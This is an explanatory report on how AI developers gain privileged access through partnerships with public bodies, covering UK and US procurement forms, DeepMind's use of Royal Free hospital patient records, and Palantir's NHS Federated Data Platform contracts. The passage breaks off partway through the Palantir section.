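# How AI developers gain privileged access through partnerships with public institutions

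## What public partnerships give AI developers, and who is meant to check them

AI developers are companies that build AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, or data systems that run on them. Hospitals, armed forces and ministries increasingly work with these companies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal spending for Congress, found in its audit *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) that US federal agencies more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024. Few public bodies could build the most capable models themselves. Industry produced nearly 90 percent of the notable models of 2024, according to a Stanford University count that GAO cites. Even a British government tool for sorting consultation responses runs on an OpenAI model, according to *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* by the campaign group Privacy International.

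A partnership usually brings the developer money, but it can also bring things that are hard to buy, such as patient records, a place in systems already in use, or regular contact with the officials who write the rules. This section covers what developers get, what the public gets in return, and whether anyone can check the exchange.

Britain's Ministry of Justice gave firms eight days to volunteer for a trial of generative AI in sorting cases, with a person supervising. Because it offered no payment and valued the contract at £0, it did not advertise it under procurement law, which governs how public bodies buy. The procurement-law scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells pointed out in *'Pro bono' or 'land and expand'?* that the winner would still receive redacted case files to experiment on, would see the Ministry's current thinking, and could keep what it learnt.

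### Data, a foothold and standing

Privileged access is access to data, systems or officials that a developer gets through a public partnership and others do not have. A partnership may provide one kind of access without the others.

The first thing partnerships can give developers is data. Machine-learning systems learn from examples, so how well they work depends largely on the quality of those examples. Public bodies hold records that no company could assemble, because people hand over their medical histories and tax affairs when they need a service or when the law requires it. Privacy law prevents most of these records from being sold. Officials on some of the more established US programmes told GAO that the government should prioritise owning its data over acquiring algorithms. But access to public data does not always include the right to train models on it. The General Services Administration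 (GSA), which buys for the whole US government, runs a platform called USAi where federal staff try out commercial models. According to Privacy International, GSA manages the underlying infrastructure so that agency data are not used to train the companies' models.

A developer gains a deployment foothold when a public body uses its product in daily work. Staff learn the product, other software connects to it, and after a while removing it costs more than renewing it. The developer also sees how its system fails on real cases. A rival can gain these advantages only by displacing the incumbent. Privacy International compares this position to the one that IBM, Oracle and Microsoft built in government in earlier decades. It is unclear how far the comparison holds for AI models, since the leading model changes so often. A senior GSA official warned agencies against committing to the AI equivalents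 of AltaVista and Ask Jeeves, two early search engines that Google overtook.

Political standing is the recognition, contacts and influence on policy that a developer gains from being a government's partner. Privacy International argues that a listing on GSA's schedule, a catalogue of pre-approved suppliers, works as a seal of approval because agencies can then buy without running their own compliance checks. Sanchez-Graells adds that a firm can cite its free projects as proof of technical ability in later bids. The contacts may matter more than the recognition. An official who depends on a developer's engineers to keep a service running talks to them often, and may also have a say in how strictly the state regulates their employer. Lobbyists can get meetings with officials but seldom have this kind of working relationship. Critics who warn of regulatory capture, in which public rules or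 enforcement come to favour the regulated firms, usually base their concern on such close relationships.

### Seven legal forms

How much outsiders can see of a partnership depends heavily on its legal form. The *Procurement Act 2023* governs most public buying in Britain. The prototype agreement is an American form, and the other forms exist in both countries. The publication duties below are British unless marked otherwise.

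| Form | How it works | What the public body must publish | Can a losing rival challenge it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open tender | Suppliers bid against each other for a contract | Tender notice, award notice, details of the signed contract | Yes, in court; an early claim blocks signature |
| Framework purchase | Buyers order from a list of suppliers that usually competed for their places | Notice of the framework, then an award notice for each order | Yes, in court |
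| Direct award | The buyer picks a supplier without open competition | A notice beforehand giving the legal ground, then award notice and contract details | Yes, in court |
| Prototype agreement (US) | The parties negotiate their own terms to develop and test something new | No standard notices, since the ordinary purchasing rules do not apply | Seldom, and the law is unsettled |
| Free or nominal-price supply | The developer charges nothing or a token sum | Often nothing, if the contract has no monetary value | Rarely |
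| Memorandum of understanding (MoU) | The parties sign a statement of intended cooperation, usually not binding and not a purchase | Nothing under procurement law | No, because there is no award |
| Voluntary testing agreement | The developer lets a government body evaluate its model, often before release | Nothing under procurement law | No, because there is no award |

A rival supplier is best placed to challenge a contract after an open tender. Under the UK government's *Guidance* on remedies, a supplier may sue if it can show that a breach of the rules caused it loss or put it at risk of loss. It generally has 30 days from when it knew, or should have known, of the problem. After announcing its choice, the buyer must wait eight working days before signing. If a claim arrives in that time, the buyer cannot sign until a court decides the case or lifts the freeze. After signature, the rival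 can usually get only damages, but if the buyer signed too early or failed to publish a required award notice, the court must normally cancel what remains of the contract. In the US, losing bidders can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) or the Court of Federal Claims.

Under a framework, suppliers compete once for a place on a list, and public bodies then order from it, for up to four years in most cases and eight in defence. The UK government's *Guidance* on frameworks lets a buyer skip further competition if the framework fixes the core terms and an objective way of choosing, such as taking suppliers in turn. An order can outlast the framework. GSA's schedule works similarly in the United States. Buyers give up some control for this convenience. Officials at the US disaster agency FEMA told GAO that they used an existing contract to meet their deadlines on an AI planning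 tool, and then could not require the supplier to test the tool after the award.

A public buyer needs a legal ground to make a direct award, meaning a contract awarded without competition. The UK government's *Guidance* on direct awards lists grounds including prototypes, a sole possible supplier, extreme urgency and certain defence needs. The buyer must almost always publish its reasons before the award, which was optional under the previous law. In *Procurement Act 2023*, the lawyer Laura Wisdom found that direct awards made up about a fifth of advertised procurements in roughly the first six months of the new Act, mostly for fairly small sums.

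An existing contract can give a supplier a legal advantage in later purchases. A British public buyer may return to its existing supplier without competition if another supplier's product would be incompatible with what the buyer already has and the mismatch would cause disproportionate technical difficulties. The official examples are patrol officers' hand-held devices and dockyard crane engines, but software easily fits the description. For five years, a buyer may also give the winner of a competition similar new work without running another, if the original tender documents announced that intention. The UK government's *Using your procurement as an enabler for future direct awards* excludes framework orders from this second route.

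The US military buys much of its new technology through other transaction agreements, which are exempt from most ordinary procurement rules. Defense Department commitments under them grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to over $18 billion in fiscal 2024, according to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025). In July 2025 the department signed such agreements, worth up to $200 million each, with four leading AI companies. These agreements attract firms that dislike the government's accounting and intellectual property rules. If the department chose a prototype's maker competitively and the prototype succeeds, it can also give that maker the production work without a second competition.

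Losing bidders have few places to take a complaint. *Seeking Connection (to a Procurement or Proposed Procurement)* (Solosky and McCarty, 2025) explains that GAO will consider whether an agency should have used this form of agreement at all, provided the protest comes before the award, but will not consider who won. The Court of Federal Claims has accepted some cases, but in a June 2025 ruling one of its judges conceded that its power over such challenges "remains uncertain" (Court of Federal Claims, 2025). The judge described "an effective jurisdictional blackout" that begins once an agency has decided to use the form and lasts until it decides to award a follow-on contract. Still, GAO found in a 2018 decision that the Army had not met the legal conditions for follow-on production, according to *OTC Legal and Protest Decisions*, a list kept by the US health research agency ARPA-H.

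Free supply can fall outside procurement rules. British law defines a public contract as one "for pecuniary interest" above a threshold value, and EU law uses the same phrase. A Slovenian company once bid €0 for a public contract on a legal information system, hoping that the win would open new markets. The EU's Court of Justice held that a contract with no identifiable financial consideration does not meet the definition (Lewis, 2020, *Meaning of contracts for pecuniary interest*). Sanchez-Graells doubts that this settles cases like the Ministry of Justice trial, because EU judges have also accepted an exchange of services as meeting the definition, and the firm that volunteered for the trial stood to receive case files and know-how. He also saw a risk that the firm would later count as the only one with the necessary knowledge, which could justify a direct award.

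American law produces a similar result in a different way. When a competitor protested against $1 AI licences for federal agencies, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) dismissed the case in *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025) because the offer was made through a change to an existing contract, and GAO does not review how agencies administer contracts. GAO did not examine the merits, according to Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts* (2025).

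Memoranda of understanding and voluntary testing agreements involve no purchase, so procurement law doesn't require public notice of them or give outsiders a right to bring a claim. A government may still choose to publish the text. According to Privacy International, British officials have described their partnerships with AI suppliers as "collaborations" rather than "procurement", arguing that they intend to scale a tool up rather than use it off the shelf. In a testing agreement, the developer also gives public evaluators, such as those at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to its model. In return, it receives their findings and gets to know the government's experts.

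### Who controls the data, and how a buyer leaves

Two terms from data protection law recur in the contracts. The data controller is the body that decides why and how personal data are used, and the data processor handles them on the controller's instructions. A hospital that sends its scans to a software firm for a second reading is the controller, and the firm is the processor. If the firm starts using the scans for its own purposes, it also becomes a controller and needs its own legal basis.

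Vendor lock-in is dependence on a supplier that makes switching slow, costly or risky. A ministry whose case files are stored in a supplier's proprietary format must pay to convert them before it can switch. Lock-in can also start with terms missing from the contract. FEMA officials told GAO that they could not share the outputs of a disaster damage assessment model with other federal and state partners because the agency had not obtained the rights when it awarded the contract. Since April 2025, the White House budget office has told agencies to include terms on data use, intellectual property and lock-in in their AI contracts.

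A break clause lets the buyer end a contract, or decline to extend it, at a set point. For example, a council might be able to leave a five-year deal after the second year. Lock-in can make the clause worthless, because the council still has the right to leave but cannot afford to.

### The usual checks and what they need

The public body is the first check on a partnership, but it often lacks the technical staff to do this well. Officials at all five US agencies that GAO asked said limited access to data scientists, software engineers and similar experts was an obstacle to buying AI. Staff on a veterans' benefits project struggled to write the criteria for choosing a supplier.

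Outside the purchasing institution, a data protection regulator can investigate and order changes, but only where personal data are involved and only once it learns that the data have moved. Auditors depend on records, and the US Defense Department does not track which of its prototype agreements led to standard production contracts, so the Government Accountability Office (GAO) could not establish how often the method delivers results. GAO can only recommend improvements, though the department agreed in this case. Legislators can summon witnesses and cut budgets if they know what to ask and enough of them care. Courts can stop a contract, but only if someone with standing sues, and the deadline may pass before that person notices anything. Freedom of information laws let the public request documents, but requesters have to guess roughly what exists, and exemptions for commercial secrets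 and national security cover much of it. Journalists need a document or a source, and can impose no sanction except publicity.

An accountability gap exists when nobody responsible for checking an arrangement has both the information and the power to do so. This can happen even when each institution does its job properly. For example, an auditor may have the figures but no authority to halt the spending, while a court that could halt it cannot act because nobody has brought a case.

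### Four questions, eight cases

The same four questions apply to each of the cases that follow.

1. What did the developer gain, in money and in privileged access?
2. What did the public body gain? Speed and price both count. Officials at the US Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award, and a GSA official credited limited-time AI discounts with saving about $1.4 billion, according to Government Executive's *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI* (2026).
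3. Who could see the terms, and did they see them in time to act?
4. Who could stop the arrangement, and at what cost?

The eight cases come from Britain, the United States and Israel. Each involves at least one AI developer and a public body, and each left enough of a public record, in contracts, rulings, audits or parliamentary evidence, to answer most of the four questions. Because the terms of partnerships tend to become public when somebody sues, leaks or opens an inquiry, well-documented disputes are overrepresented. The sample includes few partnerships that ran smoothly or that went wrong without anyone noticing, so its share of troubled cases can't be used to estimate how often such partnerships fail.

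## DeepMind and the Royal Free hospital

The oldest of the eight cases began in July 2015, when doctors at the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs public hospitals in north London, approached DeepMind about building software with patient data. DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had bought the year before, had no experience of providing health care. Within four months, and without telling the patients, the trust began sending identifiable records on about 1.6 million of them to servers that DeepMind controlled.

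### The 2015 agreement

The trust and Google's British subsidiary signed an eight-page information sharing agreement on 29 September 2015, and the transfer of records began on 18 November. Powles, a legal scholar, and Hodson, the journalist who had broken the story at *New Scientist*, reconstructed the deal from its documents in *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (2017). The data covered the results of every blood test from the previous five years and every admission, discharge and transfer since 2010, including those of people who had come in once to have a broken bone set.

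Publicly, DeepMind and the trust spoke only of an app for kidney injury, but their agreement allowed DeepMind to build tools for detection, diagnosis and decision support across many conditions and organs. It did not limit the use of AI on the data, require the records to be kept separate from Google's other data, or set a price.

In January 2016 the trust and DeepMind also signed a non-binding memorandum of understanding. They planned to predict deaths and readmissions, manage beds and read the heart traces of babies during labour. The trust hoped that working with a famous company would improve its reputation. DeepMind wanted a place to test products, advice on what to build, and data for machine-learning research. Powles and Hodson found no evidence that DeepMind used the Royal Free records for such research, but the paperwork shows that it sought privileged access for much more than one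 app.

Before the transfer, the only outside check was a standard NHS form on which DeepMind assessed its own computer security. NHS Digital, the health service's IT body, reviewed the form in December, after the transfer, and had no authority to ask why DeepMind needed the data. The trust started its privacy impact assessment nine days after signing the agreement. Nobody consulted the bodies that oversee health research and medical devices, or the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law and could have intervened had it known about the transfer.

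### An app without AI

Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, affects up to 15 percent of adults admitted to British hospitals, and doctors often notice it late. The usual sign is a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. In 2014 NHS England told hospitals to adopt a standard algorithm that compares a patient's new creatinine result with earlier ones.

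DeepMind's app, Streams, ran this algorithm. When a result suggested kidney injury, Streams sent an alert to a specialist's phone, along with the patient's earlier tests and diagnoses. The algorithm's rules were fixed, and DeepMind trained no model to produce the alerts. The Royal Free stated that Streams used neither AI nor machine learning. Its medical director, Stephen Powis, had told the health service's confidentiality adviser the same in *Request for information* (2016), a letter answering her questions. He added that the trust had applied separately for approval to do AI research on kidney injury with anonymised or pseudonymised data, and that this work had not begun.

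In talks during 2016, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman explained much of why an AI company wanted to build Streams. He described kidney alerts as a narrow start that could grow into a wider platform for patient care, and he spoke of helping to digitise and run the NHS. DeepMind later wrote that it had designed Streams to be ready for AI-powered alerts. The app gave the company a foothold for deploying its technology in hospitals, and other hospital trusts in London and Somerset soon signed up for it.

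### How the terms came out

DeepMind announced Streams in February 2016 without mentioning how many records it held. On 29 April, *New Scientist* revealed the scale of the transfer and the breadth of the agreement. A freedom of information request then led to the release of the memorandum. The campaign group medConfidential complained to regulators in June. In July, DeepMind stopped using Streams for several months while it registered the app as a medical device.

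Dame Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, advised the health service on patient confidentiality but had no statutory powers at the time. In October she set out her concerns to the Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, in *The Royal Free Hospital's sharing of data with Google DeepMind* (2016). Since nobody was yet using Streams to treat patients, Caldicott wanted to suggest that the trust suspend the monthly updates and consider taking the data back. She asked Denham's view first, to avoid prejudicing the ICO's investigation, and left the suggestion out of her December letter to the trust.

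By then the two sides had replaced the agreement. On 10 November 2016 the trust ended its contract with Google UK and signed a five-year services agreement and a separate data-processing agreement with DeepMind. DeepMind published the new contract. Streams went into regular use at the Royal Free in early 2017, while the investigation was under way.

### Why testing fell outside direct care

English law imposes a duty of confidence on doctors and hospitals, so a hospital needs a legal justification to pass identifiable records to a company. It can ask each patient for explicit consent. For research and some kinds of planning, it can apply through a committee of the Health Research Authority for permission to share records without consent. For direct care, meaning the prevention, investigation or treatment of illness in an identified person, it can rely on implied consent. For example, a surgeon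 does not ask before handing a patient's notes to a ward nurse, because any patient would expect it.

The trust relied on implied consent. Powis argued that Streams would help doctors treat the patients in front of them, unlike software that searches for trends across a population. He also pointed out that hospitals routinely test new systems on real records, and that safety rules required such testing before doctors could depend on the app.

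Caldicott agreed that testing the app mattered, but in the National Data Guardian's *Sharing of information by the Royal Free with Google DeepMind* (2016) she concluded that developing a technology is not direct care, even if the finished product will provide it. Staff had tried the prototype for 13 days in total, over three short periods, to check such things as wireless connections and whether the app's data matched the hospital's own systems. Doctors could not yet rely on the app, so the data was transferred mainly for testing, and any benefit to patients was secondary. She added that implied consent holds only where data is used in ways patients would reasonably expect, and she did not believe that they had expected this use.

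Denham reached the same result on 3 July 2017, finding that the trust had breached four principles of the *Data Protection Act 1998*. According to Digital Health's report on her letter, the trust had no valid basis for meeting its duty of confidence. It had not told patients what it was doing, which made the processing unfair and left them unable to object. The limits in its contract with DeepMind were also too loose.

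According to the law blog Inside Privacy, Denham found that the trust had failed to show that 1.6 million records were necessary and proportionate. This was a narrower finding than some reports suggested. Powis had justified the number by explaining that the national algorithm needs a year of creatinine results, but doctors look further back, for instance for an old transplant or an earlier kidney injury, and a missing history could lead to avoidable harm. The trust also could not know in advance who would be admitted. Powles and Hodson proposed a simpler design, in which the app would fetch a patient's history only after the blood test that triggers the algorithm. The trust could have compared the two designs in a privacy assessment before the project, but it did not do one in time.

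Two years later, after the trust had completed an assessment, the ICO accepted in its *Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust update, July 2019* (2019) that clinical testing had required large volumes of data to keep patients safe. The original finding of a breach therefore rested more on the trust's failure to justify the amount of data it shared than on any proof that a smaller transfer would have been enough.

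### Why the hospital answered for it alone

The 1998 Act placed legal duties on the data controller, not the processor. Denham considered the trust the controller throughout and DeepMind only its processor, so DeepMind could not be in breach of the Act.

In A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*, the lawyers Charlotte Mullarkey and David Smith called DeepMind's involvement largely "a red herring". They argued that most of the same failings would have arisen if the hospital had built and tested the app itself.

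Powles and Hodson had written a few months earlier that DeepMind was arguably a joint controller, whatever the contract called it, because it stored, structured and tested the data using expertise that the trust lacked. They cited the ICO's own example of a firm that tracks rental cars, which is more than a processor because it uses its own secret methods to decide what to collect and how to analyse it. Caldicott, too, had told Denham that parts of the contract read like an agreement between two controllers. As a joint controller, DeepMind could have shared the blame. Critics complained that Denham had simply accepted the parties' own label.

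She did not fine the trust either. The maximum was £500,000, and the law allowed a fine only if the breach was likely to cause substantial damage or distress. Mullarkey and Smith could not see how the case met that test, and nobody had reported a leak or misuse of the records. But the law firm Mishcon de Reya wrote in *Significant data breach leads to an undertaking, not a fine* (2017) that a penalty near the maximum might have seemed likely, given the seriousness of the breaches and the sensitivity of the data.

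Instead the trust signed an undertaking, a formal promise to the regulator, to establish a proper legal basis for the project, explain how it would respect confidentiality in future trials, complete a privacy assessment and commission an outside audit. Streams stayed in use and DeepMind kept processing the data. For DeepMind, the main consequence of the finding was embarrassment. Its *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned* admitted that the company had thought too much about what clinicians wanted and too little about patients and the public: "We got that wrong, and we need to do better."

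### Critics, DeepMind and the auditors

Besides consent, Powles and Hodson questioned what the public received for its data. In a separate project, Moorfields Eye Hospital gave DeepMind a million anonymised eye scans, with research approval, and DeepMind was to keep the algorithms it developed. Rivals could in theory ask for the same data, but Powles and Hodson feared that few would bother once DeepMind was ahead. They suggested that the NHS should take a stake in such products or get them free or at a discount. Their argument applies more to Moorfields than to the Royal Free, where DeepMind trained no algorithm.

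DeepMind replied in the same journal with 47 points of disagreement. It objected that the article dealt with an agreement that the parties had already replaced, that the ICO had since taken a different view of DeepMind's legal role, and that clinicians had wanted the tool. The objection about DeepMind's role has some force, since the regulator had sided with the company. The first objection is weak, because the parties replaced the agreement halfway through its term, and only after the press had exposed it. DeepMind conceded that the first contract should have been more detailed.

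In 2018, the law firm Linklaters produced the audit that Denham had required. It found that the trust's use of Streams was lawful but could be improved, and recommended that the trust end the 2016 memorandum, which DeepMind agreed no longer had any purpose. Linklaters also argued that sharing records breaches confidence only if it would trouble the conscience of a reasonable health professional.

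Caldicott rejected this argument in a letter to Denham (National Data Guardian, 2018). Linklaters had relied heavily on a 2000 court case about anonymised prescription data, decided before the *Human Rights Act* came into force. Later rulings asked what the patient would reasonably expect, rather than whether the doctor's conscience would be troubled. This makes a large difference in practice, since most doctors would have had a clear conscience about testing a kidney app. The ICO also found the auditors' approach inconsistent with accepted thinking, but it had no authority over the common law of confidence. It closed the case in July 2019 with the question unresolved.

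### Did patients benefit?

Streams had a controlled evaluation but no randomised trial. Connell, Montgomery and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of a digitally-enabled care pathway for acute kidney injury management*, compared the Royal Free Hospital with Barnet General, a hospital in the same trust that did not have the app. They tracked weekly outcomes before the launch, from May 2016 to January 2017, and after it, from May to September 2017. The main outcome was recovery, defined as creatinine within 120 percent of the patient's baseline by discharge.

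For patients who already had kidney injury when they reached the emergency department, the launch brought no statistically significant step change in recovery. The odds ratio was 1.03, where 1 means no change, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.56 to 1.87, a range that includes both sizeable benefit and sizeable harm. Recovery rates at the Royal Free began to trend upwards, but the change in trend did not differ significantly from Barnet's.

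Care itself became faster. Doctors at the Royal Free failed to recognise 33 of 266 cases (12.4 percent) before the launch and 8 of 242 (3.3 percent) afterwards. A specialist typically looked at an alert within 12 minutes. These figures are weaker evidence than the recovery results, because the researchers checked case notes for recognition only at the Royal Free and could not see whether Barnet also improved.

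*Implementation of a Digitally Enabled Care Pathway (Part 1)* (Connell, Raine and colleagues, 2019) found no improvement in recovery among patients who developed kidney injury after admission (odds ratio 1.00). Their care cost £2,123 less per patient than the comparison with Barnet would predict, with a wide margin of error (£222 to £4,024). The saving does not account for the cost of the technology.

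The hospital introduced the app along with a specialist response team and a set treatment protocol, and the researchers could not separate their effects. Barnet was running its own improvement programmes, which may have hidden a real effect. Several authors, including Suleyman, worked for DeepMind, though they reported the disappointing results openly. The public got quicker diagnosis and possibly lower costs, but there was no evidence that more patients recovered. The study's figures are also relevant to whether the data transfer was proportionate. In the five months after launch, doctors confirmed 919 episodes of kidney injury at the Royal Free Hospital, while DeepMind had received the records of 1.6 million people.

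### Streams moves into Google

During the controversy, DeepMind promised that the records would "never be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". Powles and Hodson pointed out that this assurance had little or no legal backing in the 2015 documents.

In November 2018 DeepMind announced that Streams and its team would move to Google's new health unit, and in September 2019 the Royal Free signed replacement agreements with Google Health UK. Whether this broke the promise depends on how one reads it. The trust remained the data controller, and there is no evidence that anyone linked patient records to Google accounts. But Streams had become a Google product, and patients who had been reassured by DeepMind's distance from its parent company lost that reassurance without being asked. The ICO told hospitals to put proper legal documents in place and to check on Google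 through audits and reports as well as contracts.

DeepMind had also set up a panel of nine independent reviewers in 2016 to examine its health work. Powles and Hodson doubted that reviewers picked by the company would ever seriously oppose it, but the panel was fairly blunt. Science Business reported that it pressed DeepMind to explain how it would make money and what data could go to Google's parent company, Alphabet. After the move to Google, DeepMind closed the panel, reasoning that a body designed for a British company did not suit a global business. The reviewers could publish criticism, but they had no power to block the transfer or stop DeepMind from closing the panel.

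In August 2021 Google confirmed that it was retiring Streams as it reorganised its health division. The NHS lost a tool that its staff had helped to design and had built into their routines. This differs from the usual concern about lock-in, which is that a buyer cannot afford to leave its supplier.

### The patients' lawsuit

Andrew Prismall, a former patient, sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of the 1.6 million patients. He brought a representative action, in which one person claims for everyone with the same interest and nobody else needs to sign up. This kind of claim suits large groups whose members each have too little at stake to sue alone.

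In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), a case about the tracking of iPhone users, the Supreme Court had already narrowed this route by requiring proof of damage for each person in a data protection claim. Prismall therefore sued for misuse of private information, for which courts can award damages for loss of control alone.

To keep all the patients' interests the same, the lawyers could not rely on anyone's individual circumstances, so the claim had to work for the person with the weakest case. That person needed a realistic prospect of showing a reasonable expectation of privacy in the records and a more than trivial intrusion. Some patients' records held nothing sensitive, or only what was already public. The High Court struck the claim out in May 2023 because it could not succeed for someone in that position (Taylor Wessing, 2025).

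The Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal in *Prismall v Google UK Ltd* in December 2024. The judges said that a representative claim of this kind "is always going to be very difficult to bring", as quoted in Evans's *Representative actions for mis-use of private information* (2024). Barristers at 5 Essex Chambers thought the ruling probably ended such claims in information law (*End of the road for representative information law claims*, 2025).

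Neither court held that the transfer was lawful. A patient with a sensitive record might have won an individual claim, but the legal costs would probably have been much higher than the award. No patient group has obtained damages from DeepMind or Google over the transfer.

### The veterans' records, and NHS data since

DeepMind did build an AI model for kidney injury, but it used the records of 703,782 adults treated by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. According to the summary in *Perspectives in systems nephrology*, the model predicted 55.8 percent of kidney injury episodes in hospital patients up to 48 hours ahead, with two false alarms for every correct alert. Only about 6 percent of the patients were women, so the results provide much less evidence of how well the model works for them.

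The privacy arrangements were nearly the opposite of the Royal Free's. The department's research ethics board reviewed the project, and the department removed identifying details before DeepMind received the records. The veterans did not give individual consent, but researchers often work without it when data are de-identified and a board approves. DeepMind thus used less intrusive data for AI research than it had used at the Royal Free to test an app that did not use AI.

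A British hospital would find the 2015 arrangement much harder to repeat today. Since 2018 the law has required an impact assessment before high-risk processing, placed direct duties on processors, and allowed higher fines, of up to £17.5 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Parliament made the National Data Guardian a statutory role in the same year. Hospitals can still test with real records if they can justify it. Clear advice came more slowly. Three years after the transfer, Denham (2018), in *Common law duty of confidentiality and the Royal Free London*, knew of no guidance on how to avoid a breach of confidence when introducing such technology.

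For research, the NHS has moved away from sending out copies of patient records. Its policy is that developers and academics should normally work inside secure data environments, NHS-controlled platforms where approved users analyse de-identified records and take away only results. In April 2025 the government and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, announced up to £600 million for a Health Data Research Service to give researchers a single route to such data. The service was still being set up in 2026.

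Even when data stay in place, there can be disputes over who decides their use. In 2025 NHS England paused Foresight, an AI model that university researchers were training inside one of these environments on de-identified records of about 57 million people. Family doctors' representatives had objected that the NHS had collected the records for Covid-19 research and had not consulted them about the new use. Software for direct care, including much of what Palantir's NHS data platform supports, still needs identifiable records, so their protection depends mainly on the contract and the hospital's ability to enforce it.

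## Palantir and the NHS data platform

Palantir is an American company whose software combines and analyses data from an organisation's separate computer systems. It began about twenty years ago with intelligence and military work, and has since brought Anthropic's Claude models into US military systems. In England it supplies the Federated Data Platform, which hospitals use to schedule operations, manage beds and track waiting lists. The records are as sensitive as those DeepMind received from the Royal Free, but Palantir won its main contract in a competition and works under much tighter terms. The dispute is mostly about how Palantir got into a position to win and whether the NHS can stop using its software.

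### From £1 to £330 million

In February 2020 the British government invited technology companies to Downing Street and asked how they could help with the pandemic. Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's business in Britain and Europe, told MPs that officials read out a list of needs, including pulling data together, and that Palantir offered to do that for free (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). He said the NHS paid £1 because it needed a supplier on its payment system before the contract could start. The contract was for a three-month trial of Foundry, Palantir's data platform, which became the basis of the NHS Covid-19 Datastore.

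Paid contracts followed, and Palantir held the work without interruption until the NHS put a permanent platform out to tender.

| Date | Contract | Value | Competed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | Trial of Foundry for the pandemic data store | £1 | No |
| 2020 | Follow-on deal for the data store | About £23 million | No |
| December 2022 to June 2023 | Extension | About £12 million | No |
| June 2023, for 12 months | Transition contract | £25 million | No |
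| November 2023 | Federated Data Platform | £182 million in the award notice, £330 million forecast | Yes |
| November 2026 | Two-year extension of the platform contract | Part of the forecast | No, the 2023 contract included the option |

The £23 million deal is the least documented of these. Hegarty (2026) reports in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* that the campaign group Foxglove sued over secret Covid-19 Datastore deals, and that the government conceded the case in 2021. NHS England made the next award without a new procurement, according to the notice reproduced in BidStats' *Contract Extension of the Data Platform Services* (2023). It wanted to keep Foundry running while it bought a replacement.

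The replacement took longer than the extension allowed, so in June 2023 NHS England signed another contract with Palantir. According to the official notice on Contracts Finder (2023), its purpose was a "safe transition and exit from the incumbent supplier". The trade journal HSJ reported that no open tender had been held. Cori Crider, then a director at Foxglove, complained in Digital Health's *NHS England awards £25 million contract to Palantir to transition to FDP* that Palantir had now received over £60 million without competition, which matches the sum of the three paid contracts. Five months later Palantir won the tender, so the transition NHS England had paid for did not involve a change of supplier.

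NHS England ran the 2023 tender as a competitive dialogue, a procedure in which the buyer discusses possible solutions with suppliers before asking for final bids. BidStats' *Federated Data Platform and Associated Services* records seven offers and a scoring system weighted 60 percent on quality, 30 percent on price and 10 percent on social value. Palantir led a consortium with Accenture, PwC, Carnall Farrar and NECS, an NHS support organisation, and beat bidders including Oracle and IBM.

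The contract's announced value was £330 million over seven years. In its award notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, NHS England gave a total of £182,242,760 before VAT. It said this could rise to a forecast £330 million and that neither sum was a commitment. The lower figure may cover only the first term, since Contracts Finder (2024) lists it with an end date of 15 February 2027. According to Digital Health's *NHS England awards £330m Federated Data Platform contract to Palantir* (2023), spending would depend on how many trusts joined, starting with at least £25.6 million in the first year. Critics often quote £480 million, a figure that predates the award. Computer Weekly still describes the contract as worth up to £360 million over five years and £480 million with extensions.

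### How the platform works

A hospital may keep its theatre bookings in one system, its staff rosters in another and its test results in a third. The Federated Data Platform connects to all of them, converts their contents to common definitions and shows staff the combined data. A manager can see which operating theatre is free on Thursday, which surgeons are on duty and which patient has waited longest. Ideally the platform then writes the manager's decision back into the booking system. Mosley told MPs that many older NHS systems cannot accept these updates, so someone has to type them in.

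*What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, describes the platform as an overlay that avoids copying all data into one central database. The platform does still make copies. Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat MP with 40 years' experience of building such systems, told Mosley that Palantir appeared to take extracts from hospital systems and process those, and Mosley agreed. The data are stored on Amazon's servers in London.

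Each participating hospital trust and each integrated care board (the body that plans health services for an area) has its own version of the platform, called an instance. The trust or board is the data controller for its instance, so it decides which data to include and which staff can see them. NHS England runs a separate national instance for planning, and local organisations share data with it after removing names and NHS numbers.

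### What Palantir may do with the data

Palantir is a data processor. Its software handles identifiable records, and some of its engineers can access them to keep the system running, but the company may not use them for its own purposes. Nobody outside the UK may access personal data on the platform. According to NHS England's *Contract explainer*, Palantir's only right is to provide the platform to NHS users. It may not sell or market the data, even in anonymised form, or use them to develop products, for instance by training an AI model. DeepMind's 2015 agreement with the Royal Free contained no comparable limit on AI.

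Mosley told MPs that Palantir earns money from software licences and gets no economic benefit from the data. The published restrictions are clear, and I have found no evidence that Palantir has broken them.

 Even so, the restrictions depend on control over who can see what.

In 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that NHS England had relaxed those controls in the area where data from trusts arrive before they reach the national instance. Wrigley raised the report in the Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). He said that data in that area were still identifiable and that engineers who once needed permission for each project now had administrator access. Nobody had consulted the National Data Guardian.

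Preet Kaur Gill, then the responsible health minister, replied that the only error was in the paperwork for NHS England's impact assessment, which had mentioned NHS staff but should also have covered other authorised users. She said that access was for a legitimate purpose, limited in time and logged. Ayub Bhayat, who leads the programme at NHS England, said that external contractors had to renew their access every three months and that a separate NHS England team audited the logs. These safeguards are real, but NHS England is still checking its own decisions, and an outside body learned of the change only after it was made.

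### Who owns what the NHS builds

Palantir keeps the intellectual property in Foundry. NHS England owns whatever it commissions, including the canonical data model, which is a standard set of definitions for things like patients, beds and appointments. It also owns the applications that NHS staff build.

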